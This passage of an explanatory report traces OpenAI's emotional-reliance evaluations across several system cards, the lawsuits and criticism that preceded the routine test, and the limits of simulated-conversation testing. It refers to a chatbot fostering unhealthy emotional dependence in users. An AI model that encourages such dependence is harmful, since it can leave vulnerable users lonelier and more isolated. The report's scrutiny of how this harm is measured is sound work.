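Scores from different reports are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a score of 0.688 for the August model, which had scored 0.507 two weeks earlier.

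The same report shows that test results could differ from measurements of real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, scored slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance (0.785 versus 0.812). Yet it did better in early measurements of real conversations, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both methods suggested a slight decline. OpenAI said it was investigating but released the model.

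By May 2026, OpenAI had switched to simulated conversations, in which an artificial user reacts to the chatbot's replies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that this can expose problems that emerge only over a long exchange. The fall from 0.995 to 0.963 was not statistically significant. The new test is closer to how dependence develops, but it still checks whether the chatbot's messages follow OpenAI's rules, so it cannot show whether a real person becomes lonelier or stops seeing friends.

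OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance as one of six test categories for users under 18. The other five are sexual content, gore, self-harm, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI reported that Astra improved on its predecessor in all six.

### Whether the measure or the pressure came first

OpenAI studied the chatbot's effects on users before anyone sued, but it announced the routine test only in October, after the emails, the Raine lawsuit and months of critical reporting. Seven more lawsuits followed in November.

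A technical breakthrough probably doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI was already using language models to judge responses about hate, sexual content and self-harm, and it applied the new test to the August model retrospectively. It had lacked a set of suitable conversations and an agreed definition of a bad response, and it could probably have started work on both in 2024, when it first described the risk.

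Severity and public pressure explain why emotional reliance was put on the list better than demand or ease of measurement do. The signs are rare and clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of the responses, so neither of those factors would have put it there. The difficulty of measuring it may still explain part of the delay, because in spring 2025 the staff who worried about the chatbot's tone had no score to weigh against the figures for returning users.
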